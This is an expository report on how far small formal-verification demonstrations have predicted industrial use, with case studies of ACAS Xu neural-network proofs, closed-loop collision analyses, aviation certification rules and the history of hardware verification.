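# Small demonstrations in formal verification: how well they have predicted industrial use, and what that implies for frontier AI

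## What counts as a small demonstration, and what counts as deployment?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, such as a program, chip design or neural network, meets a written specification. A computer usually checks the proof. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to the 1960s, when Floyd, Hoare and Dijkstra developed ways to prove programs correct. Researchers have published showcase results ever since, such as a proof about a single kernel, compiler or controller. Some of the techniques behind these results were later used in trains and airliners, while others were never adopted. That record is relevant to whether formal methods will put meaningful limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because proofs about neural networks have so far mostly covered small ones. To use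 the record, we need to be fairly exact about what a proof establishes and what "used in industry" means.

### Proof and testing on eight bits

A verification consists of a formal description of what the system does (the model), a formal statement of what it must or must not do (the specification), and a proof that the model satisfies the specification. A test runs the system on one input and compares the output with the expected one. A proof covers every input that the specification admits, rather than only the finite number that engineers can test.

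The absolute-value function shows the difference at a size that a reader can check by hand. Signed 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, which makes 256 values, with one more below zero than above it. The obvious program is this:

```
int8_t absolute(int8_t x) {
    if (x >= 0) return x;
    return -x;
}
```

The function follows the textbook definition of absolute value and is right for 255 of the 256 eight-bit inputs. For −128, the correct answer, 128, does not fit in eight bits, so the result wraps round to −128. The blog post *Signed Integers are Asymmetrical* shows this function returning −128 for −128 in C. The official documentation of the programming language Rust warns that the built-in version, given −128, stops with an error in debug builds but returns −128 without one in optimised code.

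A tester who draws inputs at random will probably miss this. Ten draws miss −128 about 96% of the time ((255/256)¹⁰), and a hundred draws miss it 68% of the time. On 32-bit integers the same function has one bad input in 4.3 billion, so a million random tests miss it 99.98% of the time. A careful tester would try the extreme values first, and with only 256 inputs could try them all, which amounts to a proof. But a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and in a large program nobody knows in advance which values are the extreme ones.

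We can now try to prove that the program meets a specification requiring the result to be non-negative and equal to x or −x. If x ≥ 0, the program returns x, which meets the specification. If x < 0, it returns −x, which is right only if −x is at most 127, so the proof needs x ≥ −127. But we know only that −128 ≤ x < 0, so the proof fails because it can't rule out −128, the one input the program gets wrong. *Specification and Proof of Programs with Frama-C* (Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles, 2013), a tutorial on a toolset for verifying C programs, uses the 32-bit version of this failure as a teaching example.

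A proof can fail even when the program is correct. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tool may be unable to decide whether the program is correct, and that no tool can decide this for every program. People then adjust the program, the specification or the proof and try again, much as they would after a failed test. This repeated work is a large part of the effort verification takes.

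### What the proof leaves out

The tutorial's repair leaves the program unchanged and adds a precondition, a condition that must hold before anyone calls the function. Here, x must be greater than the smallest integer. The proof then succeeds. The function still returns nonsense for the smallest integer, but the caller is now responsible for keeping that value out. Unless someone has verified the calling code, there is no proof that it does. This is a specification gap, the difference between what was proved and what people wanted to be true in the world.

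Specifications can also be too weak. Kosmatov and colleagues specify a maximum function by requiring a result at least as large as each of its two arguments. A program that always returns the largest representable integer satisfies this specification. Requiring the result to equal one of the arguments excludes that program. But if the function reads its two numbers from memory, a program can still satisfy the specification by overwriting both with zero and returning zero, unless the specification also forbids changing them.

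Experts also miss the kind of error in these classroom cases. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it whatever the inputs are. Automated checks can catch some of these errors by testing whether a specification rejects deliberately wrong outputs. According to Lahiri, the user is still the final judge, because only the user knows what was intended. For forecasting, the gap between the specification and the user's intent probably matters more than the limits of the provers, because a faster prover wouldn't narrow it.

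The model can also be wrong. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reports that a binary search which Jon Bentley had proved correct in the textbook *Programming Pearls* contained a bug that went unnoticed for two decades. The program finds a midpoint by adding two positions and halving the sum. This is correct for mathematical integers, but on a machine with 32-bit integers the sum can exceed 2³¹ − 1 and turn negative once a list holds about a billion elements. The 8-bit example has the same kind of error. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's standard library, which a great many people were using, and it broke someone's program after about nine years.

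Verification engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything a proof relies on but does not prove. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, its trusted base includes about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and any device that writes to memory directly.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified research prototypes of programs that keep data consistent across several servers in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. They found none in the proved protocols in more than eight months of looking,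 though three prototypes are a small sample.

### The main tools

In a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean, a person writes the argument and the software checks every step. Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a finite model for a violation of a property. On the 8-bit function, it would run through the inputs and return −128 as a counterexample. An SMT solver automatically decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be satisfied. Given a query for an 8-bit x below zero with −x above 127, it returns −128. If it reported that no such x existed, that result would prove the property. Abstract interpretation over-approximates all possible executions. It would record that x lies between −128 and −1, infer that −x lies between 1 and 128, and raise an alarm because 128 is above the maximum of 127. This method misses no errors of the kind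 it checks for, but it raises some false alarms.

Neural networks consist of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A prover can therefore treat each unit as two simple cases, but n units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

Certification credit is a regulator's acceptance of a proof or a qualified tool in place of a required test or review. The clearest example is in civil aviation. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software issued in late 2011, applicants can replace certain forms of testing with formal verification (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013, *Testing or Formal Verification*). Under the supplement DO-333, they also do not have to justify formal methods as an alternative method, according to NASA's *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*.

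### Small demonstrations

A small demonstration is a verification result for a system or property that researchers chose because it was tractable, not because a product needed it. The system is usually scaled down.

*DO-333 Case Studies*, by Cofer and Miller, is a clear case of a small demonstration. It applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system, a common example in avionics, to illustrate what evidence each could give a certification authority. Although the work came from an avionics company, Rockwell Collins, it was a demonstration because it did not represent a complete certification effort and no aircraft depended on the result.

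"Small" is relative to the products that a technique is meant for, and a small demonstration can still take a lot of work. Four people spent two years on Ynot, a verified database that runs in memory and handles a subset of SQL. Some demonstrations also prove only the properties that are convenient to prove. The clearest example is ExpressOS, a kernel for mobile phones with the interface of Android. Its developers proved seven security properties but not full correctness, which kept the added annotations to about 2.8% of the code. That was a sensible choice, but it makes the result weak evidence of how much work it would take to prove full correctness.

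By contrast, the speed-control software for the driverless shuttle at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport had a customer before the proof existed. Siemens subcontracted the software to the company ClearSy, which had to satisfy safety properties and keep to a budget and schedule.

Demonstrations make up a large part of the literature, even in railways, a field with unusually strong industrial ties. *Formal Methods in Railways* (2021), a survey of research papers, classed 41% of them as examples that illustrate a technique and 38% as reports of experience. Among the papers with industrial involvement, 58% were experience reports.

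A proof about a reduced system that establishes only a convenient property leaves open how much work the proof would take at full size and whether anyone can write down the property that matters. If the demonstration had no customer, nobody has yet found out whether engineers would change their habits to get the proof.

### Four steps of deployment

Huang and colleagues count a verified system as deployed if it is publicly available on the web or if several users demonstrably run it in production. Thirty-two systems passed their selection, and they could confirm that 21 were still active. They also report that teams abandoned a large percentage of the initially selected projects at or soon after completion, and that only a few systems went into constant public use. A system that is merely available to download should not count the same as one that runs an airport shuttle, so it helps to grade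 deployment in four steps.

| Step | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers have released the system or tool for others to use | ExpressOS, which users did not take up because it fitted badly with existing code |
| 2 | A company has tried it on its own product | Microsoft's VCC verifier, applied to the Hyper-V hypervisor |
| 3 | A company or public body has shipped it in a product or service that people rely on | The speed-control software of the Paris airport shuttle |
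| 4 | A regulator has credited it, or it has become default practice | Proofs in place of certain tests in civil aviation |

The scale grades the use of verification, not the success of the product. Hyper-V, which lets one computer run several operating systems, is widely used, and Huang and colleagues count it among the success stories. But Microsoft later retired the VCC tools, for reasons the survey could not establish, so step 2 is the cautious grade for the technique.

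Some cases sit awkwardly. CoCon, a conference-management system with proved confidentiality, handled submissions for two academic conferences with about 70 and 110 users. People did rely on it, so by the letter it reached step 3, if only briefly. (During the second conference a bug in the unverified web interface made privacy violations possible, which is the trusted base at work again.)

The steps do not always come in order. A company can ship verified software that it never releases publicly, and a standard can permit proofs before anyone submits one. Permission alone does not reach step 4, which requires an accepted proof for an actual product. For example, ter Beek and colleagues note that the European railway standard EN 50128 "highly recommends" formal methods for the most safety-critical software, but that recommendation is not enough for step 4. The lag is the number of years from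 the first published demonstration to a given step, so a single demonstration can have several lags.

### Three kinds of transfer

Industry often adopts something other than what researchers demonstrated. In the most direct kind of transfer, users adopt the demonstrated system itself. For example, the C compiler CompCert began as a research project with a proof of correctness and later became a commercial product.

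In a looser sense, deployment means that engineers apply the technique to other systems. They used SPARK, a programming language with proof tools, on SHOLIS, a naval system of about 27,000 lines, and later on iFACTS, an air-traffic-control system of about 250,000. Someone who followed only SHOLIS would have missed most of that deployment.

The third kind keeps a weaker version of the technique. A proof that no overflow can occur may be replaced by a check that runs with the program and stops it when an overflow occurs. In the Ada version of the 8-bit function, the language's range check halts the program at −128. Such a check takes far less work than a proof and is often good enough, but it gives a different guarantee. The fault still happens, somebody has to deal with the halted program, and in an aircraft or a reactor the halt may itself be dangerous. Forecasters have to say whether they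 count such checks as successes of formal verification, because their forecasts will look much better if they do than if they count only proofs.

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a demonstration should raise our estimate of later deployment, at a given step and by a given kind of transfer. The odds of deployment after seeing the demonstration equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is the fraction of eventually deployed techniques that produce such a demonstration, divided by the fraction of never-deployed techniques that produce one.

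Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of techniques reach step 3 and that all of them had a demonstration first. If half of the failures also had one, the ratio is 2, and a demonstration raises the estimated chance of reaching step 3 from 5% to about 10%. If only a tenth of the failures had one, the ratio is 10 and the estimate rises to about 34%. Studying famous successes gives only the numerator of that ratio. The denominator depends on demonstrations that led to nothing, which are harder to find because, as Huang and colleagues say of their own sources, published papers usually report verification efforts that succeeded.

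## Did the collision-avoidance networks lead to verified neural networks in aircraft?

The collision-avoidance networks apparently did not lead to verified neural networks in aircraft. Since 2017, researchers have published proofs about a set of small neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks are now one of the most popular benchmarks for neural-network verification. But the published standard for ACAS Xu refers to lookup tables, and there seems to be no public record of a certified aircraft that uses the networks instead. The early proofs also did not establish whether the aircraft stay apart. Two researchers checked this in 2022 and found simulated collisions, usually in less than a minute.

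### Why a lookup table became 45 networks

ACAS X is a family of systems meant to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that all large commercial aircraft must carry. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong one (3 degrees per second). A fifth advisory, "clear of conflict", means no turn is necessary. The full system also issues climb and descend advisories, but the networks cover only turns.

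The designers treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities and each outcome has a penalty. Seven quantities describe the state: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers laid a grid over these quantities and computed a score for every advisory at every grid point. In flight, the system finds the nearest grid point and picks the advisory with the best score.

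This produces a very large table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe one with 120 million grid points and five scores at each, which takes more than 2 GB even after engineers had thinned it by a factor of 180. Modern hardware can easily hold 2 GB, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimated that anything under 120 MB would be small enough for older avionics.

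To solve this, they trained a neural network to approximate the scores. Ordinary training preserved only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories, because the best and second-best scores are often close and a small error can swap them. They then put a heavier penalty on errors that could cause a swap, which raised the figure to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most safety and operational measures. They attributed this to the network smoothing over the jumps between grid points.

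A single network took longer to evaluate than the table, so the developers replaced it with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU units in six layers, with about 13,300 parameters. Together they take up less than 3 MB.

### How Reluplex works

A network accepts any input, including those between the grid points, so no number of simulated encounters can rule out a bad advisory. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built an SMT solver, Reluplex, to rule out such advisories. The name combines ReLU with simplex, the standard method for deciding whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution.

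The weighted sums in a network are linear, so simplex can handle them. The difficulty is that each ReLU unit can be active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it outputs zero). Reluplex tries to avoid going through all 2³⁰⁰ combinations for the 300 units:

1. Negate the property, so that the solver looks for an input that violates it. Write the network's sums as equations, and the input range and the forbidden outputs as bounds. Give each ReLU unit two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after.
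2. Start with every variable at zero, even if this breaks some bounds.
3. Move any variable that is out of bounds back inside, and adjust others so that the equations still hold. This is ordinary simplex.
4. Look for a unit whose two variables don't match, and change one of them so that they do. If this pushes something else out of bounds, return to step 3.
5. If the same unit keeps needing repair (five times, in the original implementation), split the problem into two, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.

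The solver also tightens the bounds as it goes. If the bounds show that a unit's input can't be negative, the solver marks the unit as active without a split. It stops when every constraint holds, which gives a counterexample, or when every branch ends in a contradiction, which proves the property.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two units, small enough to work through by hand. The network computes the absolute value of its input, like the 8-bit program in the first section, but over real numbers and so without overflow. They describe its output as identical to its input, which is true only for inputs of zero or more. Call the input x. One unit receives a = x and outputs A = max(0, a). The other receives b = −x and outputs B = max(0, b). The network's output is y = A + B.

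Suppose we ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. The solver starts with every variable at zero. This makes y too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5. To satisfy y = A + B, it also raises A to 0.5. A no longer matches a, which is still 0, so the solver repairs the unit by setting a = 0.5. This forces x = 0.5 and b = −0.5. B is 0, which is correct for a negative b, so all the constraints hold and the solver has found x = 0.5 without splitting.

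To see a proof, let x lie between −1 and 1 and ask whether y can reach 1.5. The bounds alone can't exclude it, because A and B can each be as large as 1. The solver might try A = 1 and B = 0.5, but the first needs x = 1 and the second needs x = −0.5, so each repair breaks the other unit. After a few rounds it splits on the first unit:

- If that unit is active, x is at least 0. Then b is at most 0, so B = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
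- If it is inactive, x is at most 0. Then A = 0 and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

Both branches contradict y ≥ 1.5, so no such input exists. Checking every combination would have taken four cases, but one split was enough because fixing the first unit also fixed the second. Katz and colleagues saw the same effect in the ACAS Xu networks, where splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

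### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one. The times below are totals, converted from seconds.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays under a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
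| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
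| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

This was a large advance at the time. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex and general-purpose solvers were compared on eight much simpler problems about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best general-purpose solver solved three.

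The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table. This was a real error, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the specification was wrong. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, and after seeing 35 counterexamples, the developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable.

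Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected for it, but Katz and colleagues write that this doesn't guarantee soundness. Relying on its proofs therefore means trusting the solver's arithmetic.

The finished checks in the table took about ten days of computing in total, but later tools are much faster. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists times from about one second to about 28 seconds for typical ACAS Xu instances. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 instances (139 proved, 47 violated) with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Each tool therefore needed at most six hours, although it ran on newer hardware with graphics processors. The leading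 tools now compute upper and lower bounds for each unit, layer by layer, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

The solvers are fast, but users still have to trust that their answers are correct. Three of the 13 tools in 2026 lost points for at least one wrong or unsupported answer on the ACAS Xu instances. Even so, the benchmark is essentially solved as a technical problem. A later section covers how well the methods scale to larger networks.

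### Why the proofs did not show that aircraft stay apart

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning that each is a claim about one input to a network and the resulting output. Collision avoidance is a closed-loop property, because the aircraft turns, its position changes, and the system issues a new advisory a second later, repeating until the two aircraft have passed each other or collided.

Property 3 shows how wide the difference can be. It covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and heading towards our aircraft, with one aircraft flying at least 980 feet per second and the other at least 960. They close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are at the same altitude, they meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves our aircraft about 20 feet sideways, but a near mid-air collision is usually defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally. All 42 networks provably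 never answer "clear of conflict" in this situation, but by then no turn they could advise would prevent a near mid-air collision.

A network could satisfy all ten properties and still fail to prevent a collision, and the developers concluded that a network could violate one of them, property 2, and still be safe. Katz and colleagues were aware of the limitation and suggested combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion.

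### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed-loop system was safe. They made the problem as easy for the system as they reasonably could by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. A real system faces much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

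Their method works backwards from the collisions. They divided all the states that count as a near mid-air collision into about 1.27 million small boxes by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each box, they computed all the states one second earlier that could have led there. They then ran the networks on those earlier states and dropped the ones where the networks wouldn't have issued the necessary advisory. They repeated this second by second. If a chain reaches back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system starts to operate, then a normal encounter can end in a collision. If every chain ends before reaching that distance, the system is safe.

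To keep the number of states finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and angles before passing them to the network. They could then run a network of any size or design on each rounded state, without having to reason about ReLU units. However, a proof only covers a system with the same rounding step built in. The counterexamples do apply to the original networks, because Bak and Tran replayed them there without rounding. If a collision disappeared in the replay, they rounded more finely and tried again.

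The proof attempt failed almost at once, and the collisions it found also happened with the original networks. In one, the system commands a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear. In a more worrying case, the intruder comes from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the system turns it back, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. A third collision ends a 159-second encounter. A few seconds earlier, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right just as the angle to the intruder wraps round from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input is the cause.

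The version with rounding was proved safe for part of the speed range, when the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. That version is not safe at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and the original networks allowed a collision at 964 feet per second.

Ordinary simulation would have found only some of this. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the same number that developers had used to evaluate the system. When both aircraft stayed at a constant relative altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In none of the simulated collisions was the aircraft using the system flying faster than about 450 feet per second.

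An earlier project had proved closed-loop safety for a simpler system related to ACAS Xu, with smaller networks, a shorter range and one fixed speed for each aircraft. The proof took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's method proved safety for the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds in about a minute, again with the rounding step. But the system is not safe over the full range of speeds, which shows how much a small demonstration can depend on its simplifications.

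These networks are an early prototype, as the paper's title states, so the collisions don't show that any aircraft in service is dangerous. The search also covered only the networks, not the tables they compress, so some of the collisions may come from the original policy rather than from the compression.

### Tables or networks?

RTCA, which writes avionics standards in the United States, published its standard for ACAS Xu, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), in December 2020. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, has a standard with the same title (2020). In the scope of that standard, the volume on algorithms refers to "the process of optimizing the lookup tables" and doesn't mention neural networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) also describes the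 tables as certified and as the logic used in operation. Some manufacturer could still have put networks into a product. There is no public record of this, and I would expect a first certified neural network for collision avoidance to attract some attention.

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92–99% of the states where the right answer is "clear of conflict", but on only 57–70% of the states where it is a turn. This looks far worse than the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported, but the two groups probably used different tables. The five tables of 2026 have about 90 million states each, 450 million in total, while the table in the 2018 paper has 120 million grid points. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from changes to the tables since the developers trained the networks.

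They checked the ten Reluplex properties on the tables, and four failed on at least one table. I think this falls somewhat short of showing that people spent years proving things about the networks that aren't true of the real system. Properties 5 and 7 fail only for previous advisories that Katz and colleagues had never included. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the new representation doesn't store, so it is hard to say what their failure shows. Property 8 is more informative because it holds in the table and fails in the network, which again suggests a compression error.

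The main contribution of Boniol and colleagues is to shrink the tables with binary decision diagrams instead, which weakens the case for using networks at all. A binary decision diagram represents a table as a chain of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input, and stores identical parts only once. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so many parts are identical. The five diagrams take about 12 MB in total, compared with 4.7 GB for the tables, and reproduce every advisory exactly. They are larger than the networks but far smaller than the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues had aimed for. Checking a property on the diagrams is also simple, because it only requires testing whether a set of states is empty.

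The diagrams keep only the final advisory and drop the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to handle several intruders at once. Networks keep approximate scores. Other researchers have proposed pairing the networks with a "safety net", an extract of the original table for the regions where the network is unreliable. According to Boniol and colleagues, the safety net takes at least 65 MB for each of the five tables, which cancels much of the memory saved by using networks.

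### Verified collision avoidance without networks

Proofs about the aircraft's motion are older than the proofs about the networks. In 2015, two years before Reluplex, Jeannin and colleagues analysed ACAS X as a hybrid system, a model that combines discrete decisions (the advisories) with continuous movement (the flight paths). They worked out for which positions and speeds an advisory is safe, proved this with a theorem prover, compared the result with the advisories in the table, and found conflicts in some cases. This is a closed-loop result because it concerns whether the aircraft stay apart. It applied to a version of the table under development, and it rests on assumptions about how the pilot and the intruder behave.

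NASA's DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) got closer to industrial use. The software warns a remote pilot about traffic and computes which manoeuvres would keep the aircraft "well clear" of it. NASA researchers proved its core algorithms correct in PVS, a proof assistant. RTCA included the software as a reference implementation in DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid systems. Manufacturers can use it directly or compare their own software with it.

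DAIDALUS helps aircraft stay well clear of each other, while ACAS Xu handles collision avoidance, the last resort if everything else fails, according to GlobalSpec's listing for the ACAS Xu standard. DAIDALUS also had an easier specification to prove, because "well clear" is a formula about distances and times. The ACAS Xu tables came out of an optimisation over millions of states, and nobody had written down a formula for what a correct advisory is. This difference in specification probably explains more of the difference between the two cases than the power of the provers does.

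Serres (2022), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, used modelling and simulation to support the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) safety case for detect-and-avoid systems, so here too proof did not replace simulation.

### Aviation rules for machine learning in 2026

Even a well-verified network would have had no settled route to approval. Aviation already gives certification credit for proofs about conventional software under DO-178C, but the European rules for machine learning are still proposals. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, published guidance for machine learning in several stages and proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace. The ACAS Xu networks learned to imitate a table, which is supervised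 learning, so the proposal would cover their type of system. A second proposal, due in 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025).

In September 2026, EASA (2026) still described the specifications as a proposal. It had published a proposed third issue of its guidance that June. EASA's summary of what applicants would have to show includes requirements, control of the training data, robustness testing and monitoring in operation. Formal proofs could supply part of the evidence on robustness, but the summary doesn't list them as a requirement. EASA also notes that the behaviour of a learned system may be hard to describe fully through requirements, which is the specification problem again. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard for developing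 and certifying machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

The most direct test of formal methods for this purpose is *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a study that EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published in April 2023. Its example was a network that estimates how much useful life a mechanical part has left, a maintenance task much less critical than collision avoidance. A Collins network of this type is also a benchmark in the verification competition, where Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools solved all 62 instances in 2026.

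### Where the case stands on the deployment scale

The ACAS Xu networks reach step 1. Anyone can download them, along with tools to verify them, but no company appears to have shipped them in an aircraft.

The technique has come a little closer to industrial use than the networks have. It is available in commercial software, and MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* uses the networks as a worked example for its verification library. The Collins study reaches step 2 if we count the maintenance network as Collins's own product, which is a little generous for a case study. On that reading, step 2 came six years after Reluplex, and after nine years there is no clear example of step 3.

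DAIDALUS is harder to grade. DO-365 includes it as a reference implementation, which makes verified software available to every manufacturer that builds to the standard. The networks never got that far. But a reference implementation is not yet a shipped product, so inclusion in the standard doesn't amount to step 3.

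## How did hardware proofs become routine in chip design?

Hardware proofs became routine for certain parts of chips, mainly arithmetic units and blocks of control logic. The showcase proofs of the 1980s covered whole processors, but chip companies rarely copied them and instead adopted more automatic methods that researchers developed from 1986 onwards. Intel did so in earnest after a faulty divider cost it $475 million. It now treats proofs about its processors' execution engines as standard practice. This is step 4 on the deployment scale, three steps beyond the collision-avoidance networks.

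### The first verified processors

In 1983, Mike Gordon of Cambridge University proved a small computer with 16-bit words and eight instructions correct, using LCF-LSM, a proof assistant he had built for hardware. Gordon described the computer at two levels. At the upper level, which is the programmer's view, an instruction such as "add" happens in one step. At the lower level, which includes the registers, buses and microcode, the same instruction takes several clock ticks. The proof shows that whenever the lower-level machine finishes an instruction, its registers and memory hold the values the upper level specifies. Most later processor proofs have this form.

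Warren Hunt, at the University of Texas, proved a larger design correct in 1985. His FM8501 was a 16-bit processor about as complex as a PDP-11 minicomputer. Nobody manufactured it, but a 32-bit successor, the FM9001, became a working chip in the early 1990s. Gordon and Hunt could both keep their designs simple enough to prove correct because they had no customers who needed fast chips.

RSRE, the British Ministry of Defence's research establishment at Malvern, designed VIPER, a simple 32-bit processor, for safety-critical uses such as aircraft, reactor control and weapons. According to Cullyer's *Hardware integrity*, RSRE had found commercial microprocessors unsuitable for such equipment because manufacturers documented the instructions imprecisely and changed the internal design of chips already on sale. RSRE described VIPER at several levels, from the effect of each instruction down to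 the gates.

Avra Cohn at Cambridge proved in 1987 that the top two descriptions agree. In 1988, she proved part of the next step, down to a block diagram of the chip. Nobody finished the formal verification. RSRE relied on simulation and other checks for the lower levels.

The ministry and Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed the chip, claimed more than this in their marketing, which presented VIPER as a commercial microprocessor with a proven design. Sales were poor, and in 1991 Charter sued the ministry, arguing that the claims had misled it. According to MacKenzie, in *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991), the dispute raised the question of what "proof" means. The claim was defensible if a proof is any argument that convinces competent engineers, but false if a proof has to be a complete formal derivation. Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, shows that the MP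 Tam Dalyell asked about the ministry's announcements on VIPER's reliability and its dealings with Charter, and that the minister had nothing to add. Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

VIPER was on sale, so it reached step 1. It is also an early case in which buyers heard that a chip had been proved correct, although the finished proof connected only the chip's two most abstract descriptions.

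### Binary decision diagrams and 10²⁰ states

These processor proofs took experts months. Model checking was automatic, but the first model checkers stored each reachable state separately and could handle thousands of states, or perhaps a million with effort. A circuit with just 20 one-bit memory elements can have a million states.

In 1986, Randal Bryant published efficient algorithms for binary decision diagrams (BDDs), the chains of yes-or-no questions later used to compress the ACAS Xu tables. Ken McMillan, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that a model checker could store a whole set of states as one BDD instead of listing each state.

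Engineers duplicate registers to detect faults. Suppose a circuit has two 67-bit registers, A and B, which both start at zero and load the same input at every clock tick, and we want to prove that they never differ. The circuit can reach every state in which A equals B. There are 2⁶⁷ of these, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰, so a program that listed a billion states per second would need about 4,700 years to list them all.

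The BDD for the same set is tiny. It asks for the first bit of A and then the first bit of B. If they differ, the state is not in the set. If they match, the next question is about the second bit of A. The remaining questions are the same whether the first two bits were both 0 or both 1, so the diagram needs only one copy of them. Each pair of bits takes three nodes, one for A and two for B, which makes 201 nodes in total. The model checker then works as follows:

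1. Start with the set that contains only the initial state, A = B = 0.
2. Compute every state that the circuit can reach from this set in one tick, as a single operation on diagrams. Both registers load the same input, whatever it is, so the result is the set "A equals B".
3. Repeat. The second tick adds no new states, so the search is complete.
4. Check whether the set contains a state in which A and B differ. It doesn't, so the property holds.

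If a wiring fault made the last bit of B always load 0, step 2 would also produce states in which the registers differ, and the checker would print one as a counterexample.

The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order in which it tests the input bits. If it tests all of A before any of B, it needs a separate branch for every value of A, which means more than 2⁶⁷ nodes. For multiplication, Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagrams for the middle bits of the product grow exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order.

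Burch, Clarke, McMillan and colleagues announced the new scale in the title of their 1990 paper, *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond*. Their main example was a simple arithmetic pipeline whose very regular structure made it easier to check than the number of states suggests. An irregular circuit with far fewer states can be harder to check.

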